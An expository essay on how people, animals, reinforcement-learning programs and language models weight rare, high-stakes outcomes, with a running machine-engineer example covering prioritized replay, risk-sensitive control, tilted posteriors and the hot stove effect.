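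None of these people could see how their memories had selected the cases, so perhaps they had no way to correct for it. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, Cao and Scheibehenne (2025) gave people the information they needed to correct for their own sampling. They recruited 180 participants and analysed the answers of 145. Each saw a chart with the percentage of a product's ratings at each level from one star to five, and could click on a bar to reveal the score of one review with that rating. Participants had 10 or 20 clicks, and earned a bonus for accurately estimating the average score. To correct for uneven clicking, they only had to average the scores within each bar and weight those averages by the percentages on the screen.

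When the ratings were lopsided, participants spent 11% or 12% of their clicks on a bar that held about 1% of the reviews. Their estimates were closer to the truth than the plain average of the scores they had seen, by about 7% when the rare reviews were bad and by 2% or 3% when they were good, but were still off by about 9.3% on average. So people seem to apply something like correction weights, but to correct much less than fully, even when they can see the true probabilities.

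### Weighting a memory before recalling it

Utility-weighted sampling may also be impossible for memory, because a person doesn't know what a memory contains until she has retrieved it, and so can't use its payoff to decide whether to retrieve it. Srivastava and Vul raise this objection in *Rationalizing subjective probability distortions* and propose that memory favours surprising events instead. An event that violates expectations gets more attention when it happens, which makes it easier to remember later. Disasters and windfalls are usually surprising, so a memory that favours surprises will contain many of them.

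In their first experiment, 30 students learned by trial and error which flag in each set of four was the "special" one. Occasionally the program changed the answer after a student had got it right several times. An hour later, the students recognised the flags involved in these changes perfectly, and faster than other special flags. In the second experiment, 60 students bet on simulated football matches between clubs, then on national teams drawn from those clubs. Both very unlikely and very likely results had an outsized influence on their later bets, though the effect of the likely ones is harder to explain by surprise.

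The later version of Lieder and colleagues' theory largely avoids the objection because the weighting happens when a memory forms. They suppose that an experience leaves a stronger trace when its payoff is far from what the person is used to, and that she then retrieves traces according to their strength, without knowing what is in them. But the two accounts still disagree about what is easy to remember. The engineer might predict a breakdown that wrecks a machine, and be astonished by a loud bang from a loose panel. If surprise strengthens memories, the bang may come to mind more easily than the breakdown. Correcting by payoff would then make matters worse, because a weight only works if it matches how the memory was selected.

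### Rare losses that people seem to ignore

Extreme events are often rare, and people who learn from experience tend to choose as if rare events were even rarer than they are. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested this tendency against the opposing tendency to overweight extreme outcomes. In their experiment, 250 students chose repeatedly between two pictured doors, one with a certain payoff and one with a gamble worth the same on average. After each choice, the students saw what both doors would have paid.

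| Certain payoff | Gamble | Rare result | How often students took the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| +36 | 90% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | Worse, not extreme | 91% |
| −36 | 90% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | Better, not extreme | 7% |
| +4 | 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | Better, extreme | 24% |
| −4 | 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | Worse, extreme | 79% |

In every case the students mostly chose as if the rare result would not happen, though somewhat less so when it was also the best or worst result on offer. They took the gamble 12 percentage points less often when the rare bad result was the worst on offer, and 18 points more often when the rare good result was the best.

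The last row is the most relevant to the engineer because it has the same form as her problem. Compared with the certain loss of 4, the gamble has a 10% chance of being 36 points worse and a 90% chance of being 4 points better. Probability times difference is 3.6 for both outcomes, so someone who used utility-weighted sampling would imagine the big loss half the time and have no preference. The students took the gamble 79% of the time. Someone who recalled three past results at random would miss the big loss 73% of the time and so take the gamble, which is much closer to what the students did. Mason and colleagues found that this kind of model fitted best with three results, and better still with recall slightly biased toward extreme ones.

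Extreme events do get extra weight, but in this experiment it was far too small to make up for their rarity. Losing 40 points is much less serious than wrecking a machine, and higher stakes might have had more effect. Mason and colleagues also measured only the students' choices, and did not ask how often they thought the loss occurred. The murder estimates are therefore compatible with the door experiment, because people can overestimate how common a danger is when asked and still act as if it will not happen to them.

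### Replay in the brain

So far the engineer has used remembered or imagined outcomes to make a single choice. Animals also seem to go over past experience between choices, which can affect what they do later. In rats, certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, each fire when the animal is in a particular place. During *replay*, which happens in rest or sleep, these cells fire in the same order as when the animal ran the route. According to *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, rodents replay places they recently visited, places they might visit next, and places associated with unusually large rewards.

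In 2018 the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for what an animal should replay. As *Exploring replay* explains it, each replay revises the animal's estimate of how good some action is in some place, and this is useful only if it changes what the animal would do there. The value of the replay is

gain × need,

where gain is how much better the animal will do on each visit to that place thanks to the change, and need is how often it can expect to be there, with visits in the distant future counting for less.

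Suppose a rat unexpectedly finds food at the end of a corridor. It can learn most at the last turning, then at the one before that, and so on back to the start. Before its next run, the places just ahead are most useful to it. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* notes that Mattar and Daw's theory therefore predicts mostly backward replay after a run and forward replay before one, and that the theory accounts for a wide variety of behavioural and neural data.

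The gain from replaying a memory is different from its stakes. If the engineer already stops at every suspicious noise, replaying even a terrible memory of a wrecked machine will not change what she does, so its gain is zero. If she will never work with that kind of machine again, its need is zero. By this rule, an extreme memory should lose its priority once she has learned from it, whereas under utility-weighted sampling it keeps coming to mind for as long as its trace stays strong.

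Frequent replay need not distort beliefs. If the animal updates an action's value using stored probabilities for all the action's possible outcomes, replaying it a hundred times gives the same answer as replaying it once. The order of the replays affects only how soon the estimates become accurate. Replay can distort beliefs if the animal treats each replay as a new experience, because it then learns from cases it chose for their importance.

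Experiments on people support part of this theory. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the result, though, they tended to replay paths they had visited less in the recent past, apparently to keep those memories from fading. Refreshing neglected memories gives a reasoner some protection against forgetting the uneventful cases. In the brain-imaging study *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, people who showed more replay during rest also changed their later choices more when the rewards had changed. The study proposes that surprise helps determine what people replay, much as Srivastava and Vul propose for memory in general.

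### Prioritized replay in machines

Programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, often store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. Each stored experience, called a transition, records a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. Google DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari video games in the 2010s, drew stored transitions with equal probability. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) changed DQN so that it more often drew the transitions it could learn most from.

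They measured this by the temporal-difference error, δ, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next situation, minus what the program had expected. A transition's priority pᵢ is |δᵢ| plus a small constant, so that none ever drops to zero. The probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α.

If α is 0, the program draws all transitions equally often. The larger α is, the more the program favors surprising transitions. It gives new transitions the highest priority so that it is likely to learn from each at least once.

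Prioritized replay can help most when successes are rare. In one artificial task, a program must choose correctly n times in a row to get any reward, which happens by chance only once in 2ⁿ attempts. Its memory therefore consists almost entirely of similar failures, and replaying the right transitions in a good order can help it learn exponentially faster. DQN did better with prioritized replay than without it in 41 of 49 Atari games.

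But if the program simply learns from whatever it draws, it will settle on the wrong values, as though surprising events happened more often than they do. Schaul and colleagues therefore multiply each update by a correction weight,

wᵢ = (1/N · 1/P(i))^β,

where N is the number of stored transitions. If β is 1, the correction is complete. If it is less than 1, the effective weight of each transition is still proportional to its priority raised to the power α(1 − β). Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it steadily to 1 by the end of training. They reasoned that a program's estimates are in flux early on anyway, so that a small bias matters mainly when they are about to settle.

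The engineer's problem shows roughly how large the bias can be. Suppose a program has a long record of machines that kept running after a noise, with cracks, worn parts and harmless noises in their true proportions, and uses it to learn only the average payoff of running on. The correct answer is −20.9. With α at 0.6, one of the settings Schaul and colleagues chose, and no correction, the program settles at about −108. With β at 0.4 it settles at about −67, roughly as if 3% of the noises came from cracks. It reaches −20.9 only with β at 1. If stopping loses 5 units, all three estimates lead to the right decision, which is to stop. If stopping lost 50, a program that had finished learning with β at 0.4 would stop the machine when it should keep it running.

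The example also shows that surprise is an imperfect guide to what is worth learning. Even when the program knows the average exactly, a crack is still about 1979 units worse than average, so it keeps its high priority although there is nothing left to learn from it. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. In their Atari experiments, they also limited rewards and errors to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable. On that scale a worn part and a cracked shaft are equally bad, so the program could not have given the crack higher priority because of its higher stakes.

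These formulas are still in use. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) restates the same bias and correction, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies them to training language models. Even a full correction only restores the proportions in the program's memory, which may differ from those in the world if the program has avoided some actions.

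### Value and rarity in language models

Language models produce text by repeatedly sampling the next word or word fragment from a probability distribution. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested whether the resulting answers lean towards what is good as well as what is common. For each of 36 topics, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, they asked GPT-4 for the average number, the ideal number and the first number that came to mind. If values played no part, the first number that came to mind would be as likely to fall on the ideal's side of the average as on the other. It fell on the ideal's side for 24 of the 36 topics.

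This first result is weak. With its randomness turned off, the model gave a spontaneous answer of about 3 to almost every question, and even answered 4 for the number of calories a person consumes in a day. Since the ideal was usually lower than the average (for lies, parking tickets and so on), a habit of giving small numbers would look like a preference for good outcomes.

Another experiment deals with this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave the model 100 examples of how many hours people spent on it, averaging 45. In some versions they described glubbing as healthy and put higher grades beside higher numbers, while in others they did the opposite. The model reported the average accurately in every version, but when they asked for the first number that came to mind, its answer was shifted towards the better-graded numbers. A bias towards small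 numbers can't explain shifts in both directions.

A later version of the paper used a plainer question and many more topics, and GPT-4's answer fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of 444 topics. The tendency was generally stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. In Llama 3, for instance, it appeared in 61% of topics for the smallest base model and 78% for the largest instruction-trained one. When GPT-4 played a doctor estimating how long patients would take to recover, its answer was on the ideal side for 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, and the ideal was usually the shorter time.

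A person who uses utility-weighted sampling thinks of disasters as readily as windfalls, whereas the model's answers lean only towards good outcomes. This difference matters for safety because a hospital that relied on the model would tend to plan for recoveries that are too quick. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary of the research, recommends correcting or re-weighting the model's output when answers need to match real frequencies.

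Re-weighting may be impossible, though, if a model's answers hardly vary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of its answers. If an engineer asked such a model to imagine what was wrong with her machine, one case at a time, it might never mention the crack, and she would have no answers about it to re-weight.

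She would do better to ask for the probabilities directly. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution, it did so almost perfectly. That was easy because the prompt contained the numbers, but asking directly also helped when the prompt did not contain them. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, asking the model once for the percentage of people giving each answer produced less than half the error of asking it to play 100 different people in turn. Answers also became less varied with each stage of instruction training in the one family of models where Jang and colleagues could follow every stage. Such a model may therefore contain much better information about rare outcomes than its individual answers suggest.

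Models can also neglect rare events when they learn from experience. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose 100 times between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble. One version of the gamble paid 1 point with 90% probability and otherwise lost 10, so it lost slightly on average. People took it 71% of the time, and the models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received its history. The reverse version paid 10 points with 10% probability and otherwise lost 1, so it gained slightly on average. People took it only 28% of the time, Gemini even less often, and GPT-4o mini somewhat more often.

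The reasons seem to differ between people and the models. People's choices reflected a longer stretch of experience, and their sensitivity to a rare event faded for a few rounds and then grew again. The models mostly chose whichever option had just given more points, which in the first version means gambling about nine times in ten. After losing 10 points, they avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. They did this even when the prompt listed every earlier result, so they didn't need to remember the loss.

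## Putting stakes into the probabilities themselves

An engineer who imagines too many cracks can, in principle, correct for it by giving each one less weight. She could also put the stakes directly into her credences, treating a cracked shaft as more probable because it would do so much damage. Her choices will stay the same if she adjusts her payoffs to match. Otherwise, she will become more cautious or more reckless, depending on how she changed her credences, and those credences will no longer indicate how often shafts crack.

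### One set of choices, many probabilities

An action's expected payoff depends on the product of each hypothesis's probability and payoff, and on nothing else about them. Let p(s) be the engineer's credence in cause s, u(a, s) the payoff of action a if s is the cause, and w(s) any positive number. Then

Σ p(s) u(a, s) = Σ [p(s) w(s)] · [u(a, s) / w(s)].

If she multiplies her credence in each cause s by w(s) and divides every payoff under that cause by the same w(s), each action's expected payoff stays the same. The new credences may not sum to one, but she can divide them all by their total and multiply all the payoffs by that total. When the weights come from payoffs, the rescaled credences form a tilted distribution.

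Suppose she uses the stakes as weights, so that a crack gets 399 times the weight of the other two causes.

| Cause of the noise | Original credence | Tilted credence | Adjusted payoff of running on | Adjusted payoff of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.181 | 0 | −24.9 |
| Worn part | 0.09 | 0.018 | −49.8 | −24.9 |
| Cracked shaft | 0.01 | 0.801 | −24.96 | −0.06 |

The expected payoffs are still −20.9 for running on and −5 for stopping. Utility-weighted sampling would make her imagine each cause with a frequency equal to its tilted credence. The two actions now differ by 24.9 whatever the cause, so all the differences in stakes have moved from the payoffs into the credences. As long as she adjusts the payoffs of every other option in the same way, the tilt will never change her choice.

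### What choices cannot reveal

This makes it hard to work out a person's credences from her choices. Someone who watches the engineer stop the machine can't tell whether she thinks cracks are rare and ruinous or common and fairly mild. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a probability and a utility from a person's preferences, provided they obey certain axioms. But the probability is unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to the person in every state of the world. Savage's axioms rule out some violations of that assumption, but not all.

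In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies to illustrate the problem. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a woman doesn't care whether she wins a dollar if the rate is 100 or wins one if the rate is 150. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she thinks them equally likely. But the prize is 100 yen in the first case and 150 in the second, so an observer who assumes that a *yen* is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she gives the first a probability of 60%. Her choices are consistent with either assumption.

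A side bet on the crack would not reveal the engineer's credence either, because a small prize may be worth more or less to her when the machine is in pieces. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) therefore uses both her actual preferences and those she would have if the causes had certain hypothetical probabilities, and requires the two sets to be consistent. Her preferences under the hypothetical probabilities show how much she minds a crack, which makes it possible to work out how likely she actually thinks one is.

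According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this method does not guarantee a unique answer, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities. Another set of axioms does guarantee a unique answer. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) develops a related approach in which she also ranks lotteries whose prizes include the state itself, such as an even chance of "cracked shaft and a bonus" or "sound shaft and no bonus". Each solution needs information that her ordinary decisions about machines would never provide.

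*Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that two sets of credences and payoffs can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. It rejects the view that if two sets always lead to the same choices, there is no fact about which one a person has. The engineer's case supports the paper's position. She would be surprised to open a hundred machines and find only one cracked shaft if she really thought 80% of these noises came from cracks, but not if the 80% were only a bookkeeping device.

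### Pessimism as a safeguard

Some methods tilt the probabilities without adjusting the payoffs, and so do change choices. In risk-sensitive control, which engineers developed in the 1970s and economists later took up, the decision-maker ranks actions by

−(1/θ) log Σ p(s) exp(−θ u(a, s)),

where θ is a positive number. If θ is close to zero, this is nearly the expected payoff. As θ grows, the worst outcome counts for more and more. With θ at 0.001, running on is worth −62.8 instead of −20.9, while stopping is still worth −5.

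The same formula comes out of a game against an opponent. The engineer picks an action, then the opponent replaces her credences p with the distribution q that is worst for her, but has to pay for moving away from p. The value of the action is

min over q of { Σ q(s) u(a, s) + (1/θ) KL(q‖p) },

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The opponent's best choice is

q(s) ∝ p(s) exp(−θ u(a, s)).

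When applied to the option of running on, this tilt raises the probability of a crack from 1% to about 6.9%. Under q, running on has an expected payoff of −139.6, the opponent's penalty is 76.9, and the total is again −62.8.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues use games of this kind to model a decision-maker who has a good approximate model but fears that it is slightly wrong. They relate these games to the risk-sensitive formula and to an older theory in which people judge each action by the least favourable of several probability distributions. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) separates the fear that a model is wrong from uncertainty about an unknown parameter within it, and allows for an aversion to each.

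The tilt is mild for ordinary uncertainty but severe for rare disasters. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture from QuantEcon's online economics course, shows that when payoffs follow a bell curve, the tilt lowers the average by θ times the variance and leaves the spread unchanged. The value of the action is then halfway between the old and new averages. If the payoff of running on followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance as in the engineer's problem, the tilted average would be about −60. The actual tilted average is −139.6, because nearly all the variance comes from one very bad outcome.

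The tilted distribution would also be strange as a set of beliefs, because it depends on which action the engineer is considering. Stopping the machine has the same payoff whatever caused the noise, so the opponent gains nothing by changing the probabilities, and the chance of a crack stays at 1%. If the engineer took q as her credence, she would think a crack 6.9% likely while considering whether to run the machine and 1% likely while considering whether to stop it, even though the noise is the same in both cases.

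An economist who sees only her choices can explain the tilt in several ways. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* describes how the same kind of weights can represent an investor's dislike of risk, mistaken beliefs, or doubts about a model. Asking people what they expect can help distinguish these explanations. The lecture cites work by Monika Piazzesi and colleagues, who used surveys of professional forecasters and attributed part of what looked like dislike of risk to distorted beliefs.

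Whether the pessimism is worthwhile depends on how good the original credences are. If stopping lost 50 units instead of 5, an engineer who maximised expected payoff would run the machine, while one who used θ = 0.001 would stop it. If the 1% figure was right, the second engineer would lose an average of 29 more units per noise.

Economists often choose θ by asking whether the available data could distinguish the tilted model from the original. If cracks caused 6.9% of noises, a log of a thousand noises should contain about 69 caused by cracks. An engineer whose log contains only ten has little reason to worry that the rate is that high. If her log covers only 20 noises, none of them caused by cracks, she can't rule out 6.9%, because at that rate she would still see none about 24% of the time.

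### Optimism as a by-product

Another tilt makes the disaster look almost impossible. It appears in the method that Lacoste-Julien and colleagues proposed for fitting an approximate posterior to a decision. They could not calculate the extra loss from a poor fit directly, so they maximised something easier. They first added a constant M to every payoff to make them all positive. Writing U for the payoffs after this addition, they used the inequality

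log Σ p(s) U(a, s) ≥ Σ q(s) log U(a, s) − KL(q‖p).

The left side is what the engineer wants to make large, since the action with the highest expected payoff also has the highest logarithm. The right side is a lower bound on it for any q. Without restrictions on q, the best choice is

q(s) ∝ p(s) U(a, s),

which makes the two sides equal.

Suppose she adds 2001 to each payoff. For running on, U is then 2001 if the noise is harmless, 1991 if it is a worn part and 1 if it is a crack. The tilted probability of a crack falls to about 0.000005, because tilting gives more weight to cases in which the action turned out well. If many engineers kept machines like this one running and then entered a draw in which the chance of a prize was proportional to U, only about five in a million winners would have had a cracked shaft.

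The engineer can still make the right choice by comparing the bounds. The bound is log 1980.1, or about 7.591, for running on and log 1996, or about 7.599, for stopping, so she stops. But if she takes the q for running on as her credences, she makes the wrong choice even in the decision she fitted it for. When she calculates expected payoffs from that q, running on seems to lose only 0.9 units, so she keeps the machine running.

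When an action is a rule for labelling thousands of cases, there are too many possible actions to compare all their bounds. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues' algorithm instead alternates between finding the best q for the current action and finding the best action for the current q. In the engineer's problem, the algorithm stays at whichever action she starts with, even if it is the wrong one. If she starts with running on, for example, the best q for that action gives the crack almost no probability, so running on looks best again. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly produce a distribution whose best action is the right one.

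They also offer a simplified version that replaces the logarithm with a straight-line approximation. Its best unrestricted q is proportional to p(s) exp(u(a, s)/M), which is the risk-sensitive tilt with the sign reversed. With M at 2001, this lowers the chance of a crack only to about 0.37%, which is still high enough to make the engineer stop. This version therefore finds the right action even if her initial choice is to run on.

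The size of the optimistic tilt depends on the constant added to every payoff. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues point out that this constant changes q, even though it never changes which action is best. If the engineer adds 4000 instead of 2001, the tilted probability of a crack is 0.5%. If she adds 20,000, it is 0.9%. With a large enough constant, the tilt disappears and the method becomes ordinary approximate inference. They recommend adding as little as possible to get the strongest effect, and ignoring the most extreme losses when setting the constant, since a single enormous loss would otherwise require a constant so large that the tilt disappears. But in a problem like the engineer's, the extreme loss is the one that matters.

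### Ordering a spare shaft

A colleague who sees one of these tilted distributions may mistake it for a forecast. Suppose he can order a spare shaft for 100 units. It will be worth 600 if the machine's shaft is cracked and nothing otherwise, so he should order it only if the chance of a crack is above one in six.

| Where he gets the probability | Chance of a crack | Expected gain from ordering |
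|---|---|---|
| Original credences | 1% | −94 |
| Pessimistic tilt, θ = 0.001 | 6.9% | −58 |
| Pessimistic tilt, θ = 0.002 | 35.5% | +113 |
| Stakes used as weights | 80% | +381 |
| Optimistic tilt, M = 2001 | 0.0005% | −100 |

The true expected gain is −94 in every row. If he uses the 80% figure, he orders the shaft expecting to gain 381 units, but loses 94 on average. With θ at 0.001, the error is too small to change his decision, but doubling θ makes him order the shaft.

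The optimistic tilt gives the right answer about the spare but is harmful in other decisions. Suppose a safety guard costs 2 units and prevents injuries costing 500 units if the shaft is cracked. If the probability of a crack is 1%, the guard is worth buying, with an expected gain of 3 units. At the tilted probability of 0.0005%, it looks like a waste of money.

The colleague can avoid the mistake if he knows the weights. He can divide the spare's payoffs by them, as the engineer did with hers, and get −94 again. Or he can divide the tilted credences by the weights and rescale them, which turns 80% back into 1%. This works only if the figures are accurate. If he rounds the optimistic 0.000005 up to 0.00001 before undoing that tilt, he gets 2% instead of 1%. If the engineer has replaced the tilted distribution with a simple curve that only roughly fits it, dividing by the weights will not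 recover her original credences.

She can also mislead herself if she adopts the 80% figure and forgets to adjust the payoffs, because she then counts the damage from a crack twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. Keeping the machine running then seems to lose about 1600 units, so she would shut it down even if doing so lost 1000, although the true expected loss from running it is 20.9.

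### Tests of the optimistic tilt

Researchers fit tilted posteriors hoping to make a simple approximation more accurate where the decision needs it, but their experiments mostly found small gains. In Lacoste-Julien and colleagues' own tests, a program sorted simulated cases into two classes, with different penalties for the two kinds of mistake. Scores ran from 0, for choices as good as the true posterior would give, to 1, for always making the opposite choice. When one mistake was 20 times as bad as the other, an ordinary bell-curve approximation scored 0.1891, and fitting it to the losses improved this only to 0.1890. Expectation propagation, a better approximation that ignored the losses, scored 0.0033.

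Kuśmierczyk and colleagues extended the method to decisions with a continuous range of options, such as predicting how often someone will listen to a musician. On data from the music service Last.fm, the tilt reduced losses by 1% to 4%. On a small, well-known dataset about coaching in eight schools, it reduced them by 1%, measured on the same data used to fit the model. In the music experiment, ordinary inference was about ten times faster than the tilted version.

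*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) combined the tilt with expectation propagation. On simulated measurements for the nuclear plant example, the new method shut the plant down, while a method like Lacoste-Julien and colleagues' still left it running. But in a larger set of simulated decisions, adding the tilt made no statistically significant difference to either approach. Switching to expectation propagation made the choices far better, with or without the tilt.

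Morais and Pillow's method stores the effect of the payoffs as a separate factor, so a colleague can remove that factor and reuse the rest as an approximation to the posterior. Some of the payoffs' influence may remain, however, because the method fits the other factors while the payoff factor is present.

*Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Roberts and Gal, 2018) reports the most encouraging results. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its internal settings instead of a single value for each. Cobb and colleagues trained such networks to label every pixel in photographs of streets, and gave higher payoffs for recognising pedestrians, cyclists and cars than for trees or sky. They scored the overlap between the labelled regions and the real ones from 0 to 1. This weighting raised the score for cars from 0.28 to 0.39 and for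 pedestrians from 0.06 to 0.13, and barely changed the scores for roads, pavements and trees.

Most of the gain in average payoff, though, came from taking the stakes into account when choosing labels, which doesn't change the probabilities. The ordinary network scored 0.619 when it gave each pixel its most probable label, and 0.676 when it used the same probabilities but chose the label with the highest expected payoff. Training with the tilt as well raised the score to 0.685, so the change in how labels were chosen accounted for about six-sevenths of the total improvement.

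Cobb and colleagues also tested a more common way to put stakes into a network, which is to count mistakes on important classes more heavily during training. They simulated blood tests for patients who were healthy or had moderate or severe diabetes, and set a very high penalty for calling a sick patient healthy. All the networks avoided that mistake. The ordinary network correctly identified 76% of healthy patients and the tilted one 90%, but the network with weighted training identified only 15%. Cobb and colleagues say this happened because the weights made the network fit mislabelled examples too closely. Double counting probably contributed, because the penalties affected the network's probabilities during training and were applied again when it chose a diagnosis.

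### Correcting the decision instead

A rival approach leaves the approximate posterior as it is and changes what happens afterwards. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, call it "conceptually unappealing" that a tilted posterior has to change whenever the payoffs do, even without new evidence. Their example is a program that can either label a picture or refer it to an expert. Disagreeing about how heavily to penalize a referral gives users no reason to disagree about what is in the picture.

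Vadera and colleagues therefore train a second network to adjust the first one's predictions for a given set of payoffs. When the payoffs change, they retrain only the second network. On a standard set of small photographs, randomly rotated to make them harder to recognise, this gave a lower average loss than the uncorrected predictions or a tilted posterior, whatever the penalty for a referral. On simpler simulated data, the gains were smaller than the variation between datasets.

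The adjusted predictions are still tilted, because the second network is trained toward the same product of probability and payoff as before, now applied to predictions instead of the posterior. The method is safer for reuse because it keeps the original posterior, which a colleague with a different decision can go back to. Training the second network doesn't require knowing the right answers, which is convenient but means that this step can't detect errors in the original predictions.

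The method in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* does learn from the right answers. It summarises the approximate predictions as percentiles and feeds these to a small neural network, which outputs a decision. The network trains on past cases to minimise the losses its decisions would have caused, with a penalty for straying too far from the textbook decision. If an approximation regularly understates the chance of high values, the network can learn to compensate. The method beat the tilted posterior on the Last.fm data when overestimates and underestimates led to different losses.

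To learn a stopping rule this way, the engineer would need records of what happened after many earlier noises, including enough cracks to learn from. At one crack per hundred noises, a log of 200 noises would contain about two cracks. Her new rule might then reflect the peculiarities of those two machines, so the penalty would have to keep her close to the textbook rule.

### Separate samples for separate purposes

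A reasoner can also use tilted distributions for calculation without ever treating them as beliefs. Morais and Pillow mention target-aware Bayesian inference, which Tom Rainforth and colleagues developed in 2020 to estimate expected payoffs by importance sampling. It splits the calculation into parts and draws a separate set of samples for each, rather than one set for everything.

The engineer wants the average of running on minus stopping. The cases where running on is better add 0.90 × 5 = 4.5, and the cases where it is worse subtract 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1995 = 20.4, so the difference is −15.9. To estimate the 20.4, she could leave out harmless noises and imagine a crack 90% of the time and a worn part 10% of the time. Each crack then contributes 19.95/0.9, or about 22.2, and each worn part 0.45/0.1, or 4.5. At those frequencies, the average is exactly 20.4.

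This avoids the bias of self-normalised importance sampling. She chose the sampling probabilities, so she knows the exact weights and doesn't have to divide by their total. A single sample from each part gives an estimate that is right on average, although any one estimate may be far off.

In harder problems, the engineer may know only the relative sizes of her credences, not the total she must divide them by to make them sum to one. Target-aware inference then uses a third set of samples to estimate that total. It is best to draw this set from the posterior itself, without weighting by payoffs. A colleague who wants to know how often shafts crack could use those samples, while the engineer uses the other two sets to decide about her machine.

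## Exploration that avoids danger and stops learning

The engineer bases her credences on her log of past noises, and her decisions determine what goes into that log. If one bad result makes her avoid an option, she collects no more evidence about it, so she may never correct a mistaken belief that it is bad. If she mistakenly believes an option is good, she keeps choosing it and finds out after a few more tries.

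### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and change, and observers usually attribute this to their character or culture. Denrell and March explored the possibility that the apparent aversion results instead from how people and organisations learn.

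Suppose an option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, so it is worth +1 on average, and the alternative is a safe payoff of 0. A thousand agents try the option, and each abandons it as soon as the average of their own results falls below 0. About 500 get −1 on their first try and quit, believing that the option pays −1. The other 500 get +3 and start out too optimistic, but they keep trying the option, and most of their averages fall towards +1. About 44 of them later lose often enough to quit. In the long run, about 544 agents have abandoned the better option, and the average of all thousand estimates is about −0.05.

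Pooling all the agents' raw results avoids the bias in their individual estimates. Suppose everyone stops after at most two tries. On average, 500 agents have one result each and 500 have two. The average of their estimates is +0.5, but the average of all 1500 results is +1, which is correct. The first average is too low because it gives an agent who tried once as much weight as one who tried twice.

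If losses are rare and severe, early experience is instead likely to make the risk look smaller than it is. An engineer who keeps her machines running through 20 noises has an 82% chance of meeting no cracked shaft. If she meets none, she will estimate that running on loses about 0.9 units on average, when the correct figure is 20.9. She may be reckless until she meets her first cracked shaft, and then never run a noisy machine again.

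### Incomplete evidence and misread evidence

The agents who quit after one try treat the little evidence they have as though it were plentiful. An ideal Bayesian would not do that. Suppose she starts out thinking that the chance of a +3 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After one loss, she estimates the option's average payoff at +0.33 and tries again. After three straight losses, she estimates it at −0.2 and may give up, but she still thinks there is a 32% chance that the option is better than the safe one.

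She is uncertain, but her beliefs are not biased. As with the engineer's choice of tests, choosing what to sample does not bias an ideal Bayesian, so her estimates will be correct on average across all the options she thought she might meet.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate an option's value. Their average error can still be zero if the overestimates are fewer but larger. The paper also shows that the hot stove effect can occur when a learner merely chooses an option less often after bad results, without abandoning it completely.

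### Why the averages come out too low

A similar problem affects clinical trials and online experiments, where researchers often collect more data on whatever looks promising. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the plain average of each option's results is then too low in expectation, provided that the researchers' method meets two conditions:

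- If the method would choose an option, it would still choose it if that option's average so far were higher and everything else, including the number of samples, were the same.
- When the method does not choose an option, that option's results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

The only exception is when an option's own results don't affect how often the method samples it. Many standard methods meet both conditions, including "greedy" sampling, which always picks the option with the best average so far.

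Suppose two treatments succeed with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂. A doctor tries each on one patient, then gives a third patient whichever did better, or the first treatment if they tie. The expected error in the first treatment's success rate is

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁) μ₂.

If both treatments work half the time, each will appear to work 43.75% of the time on average. A treatment that fails on its first patient may never be tried again, while one that succeeds gets another trial, which tends to lower its average.

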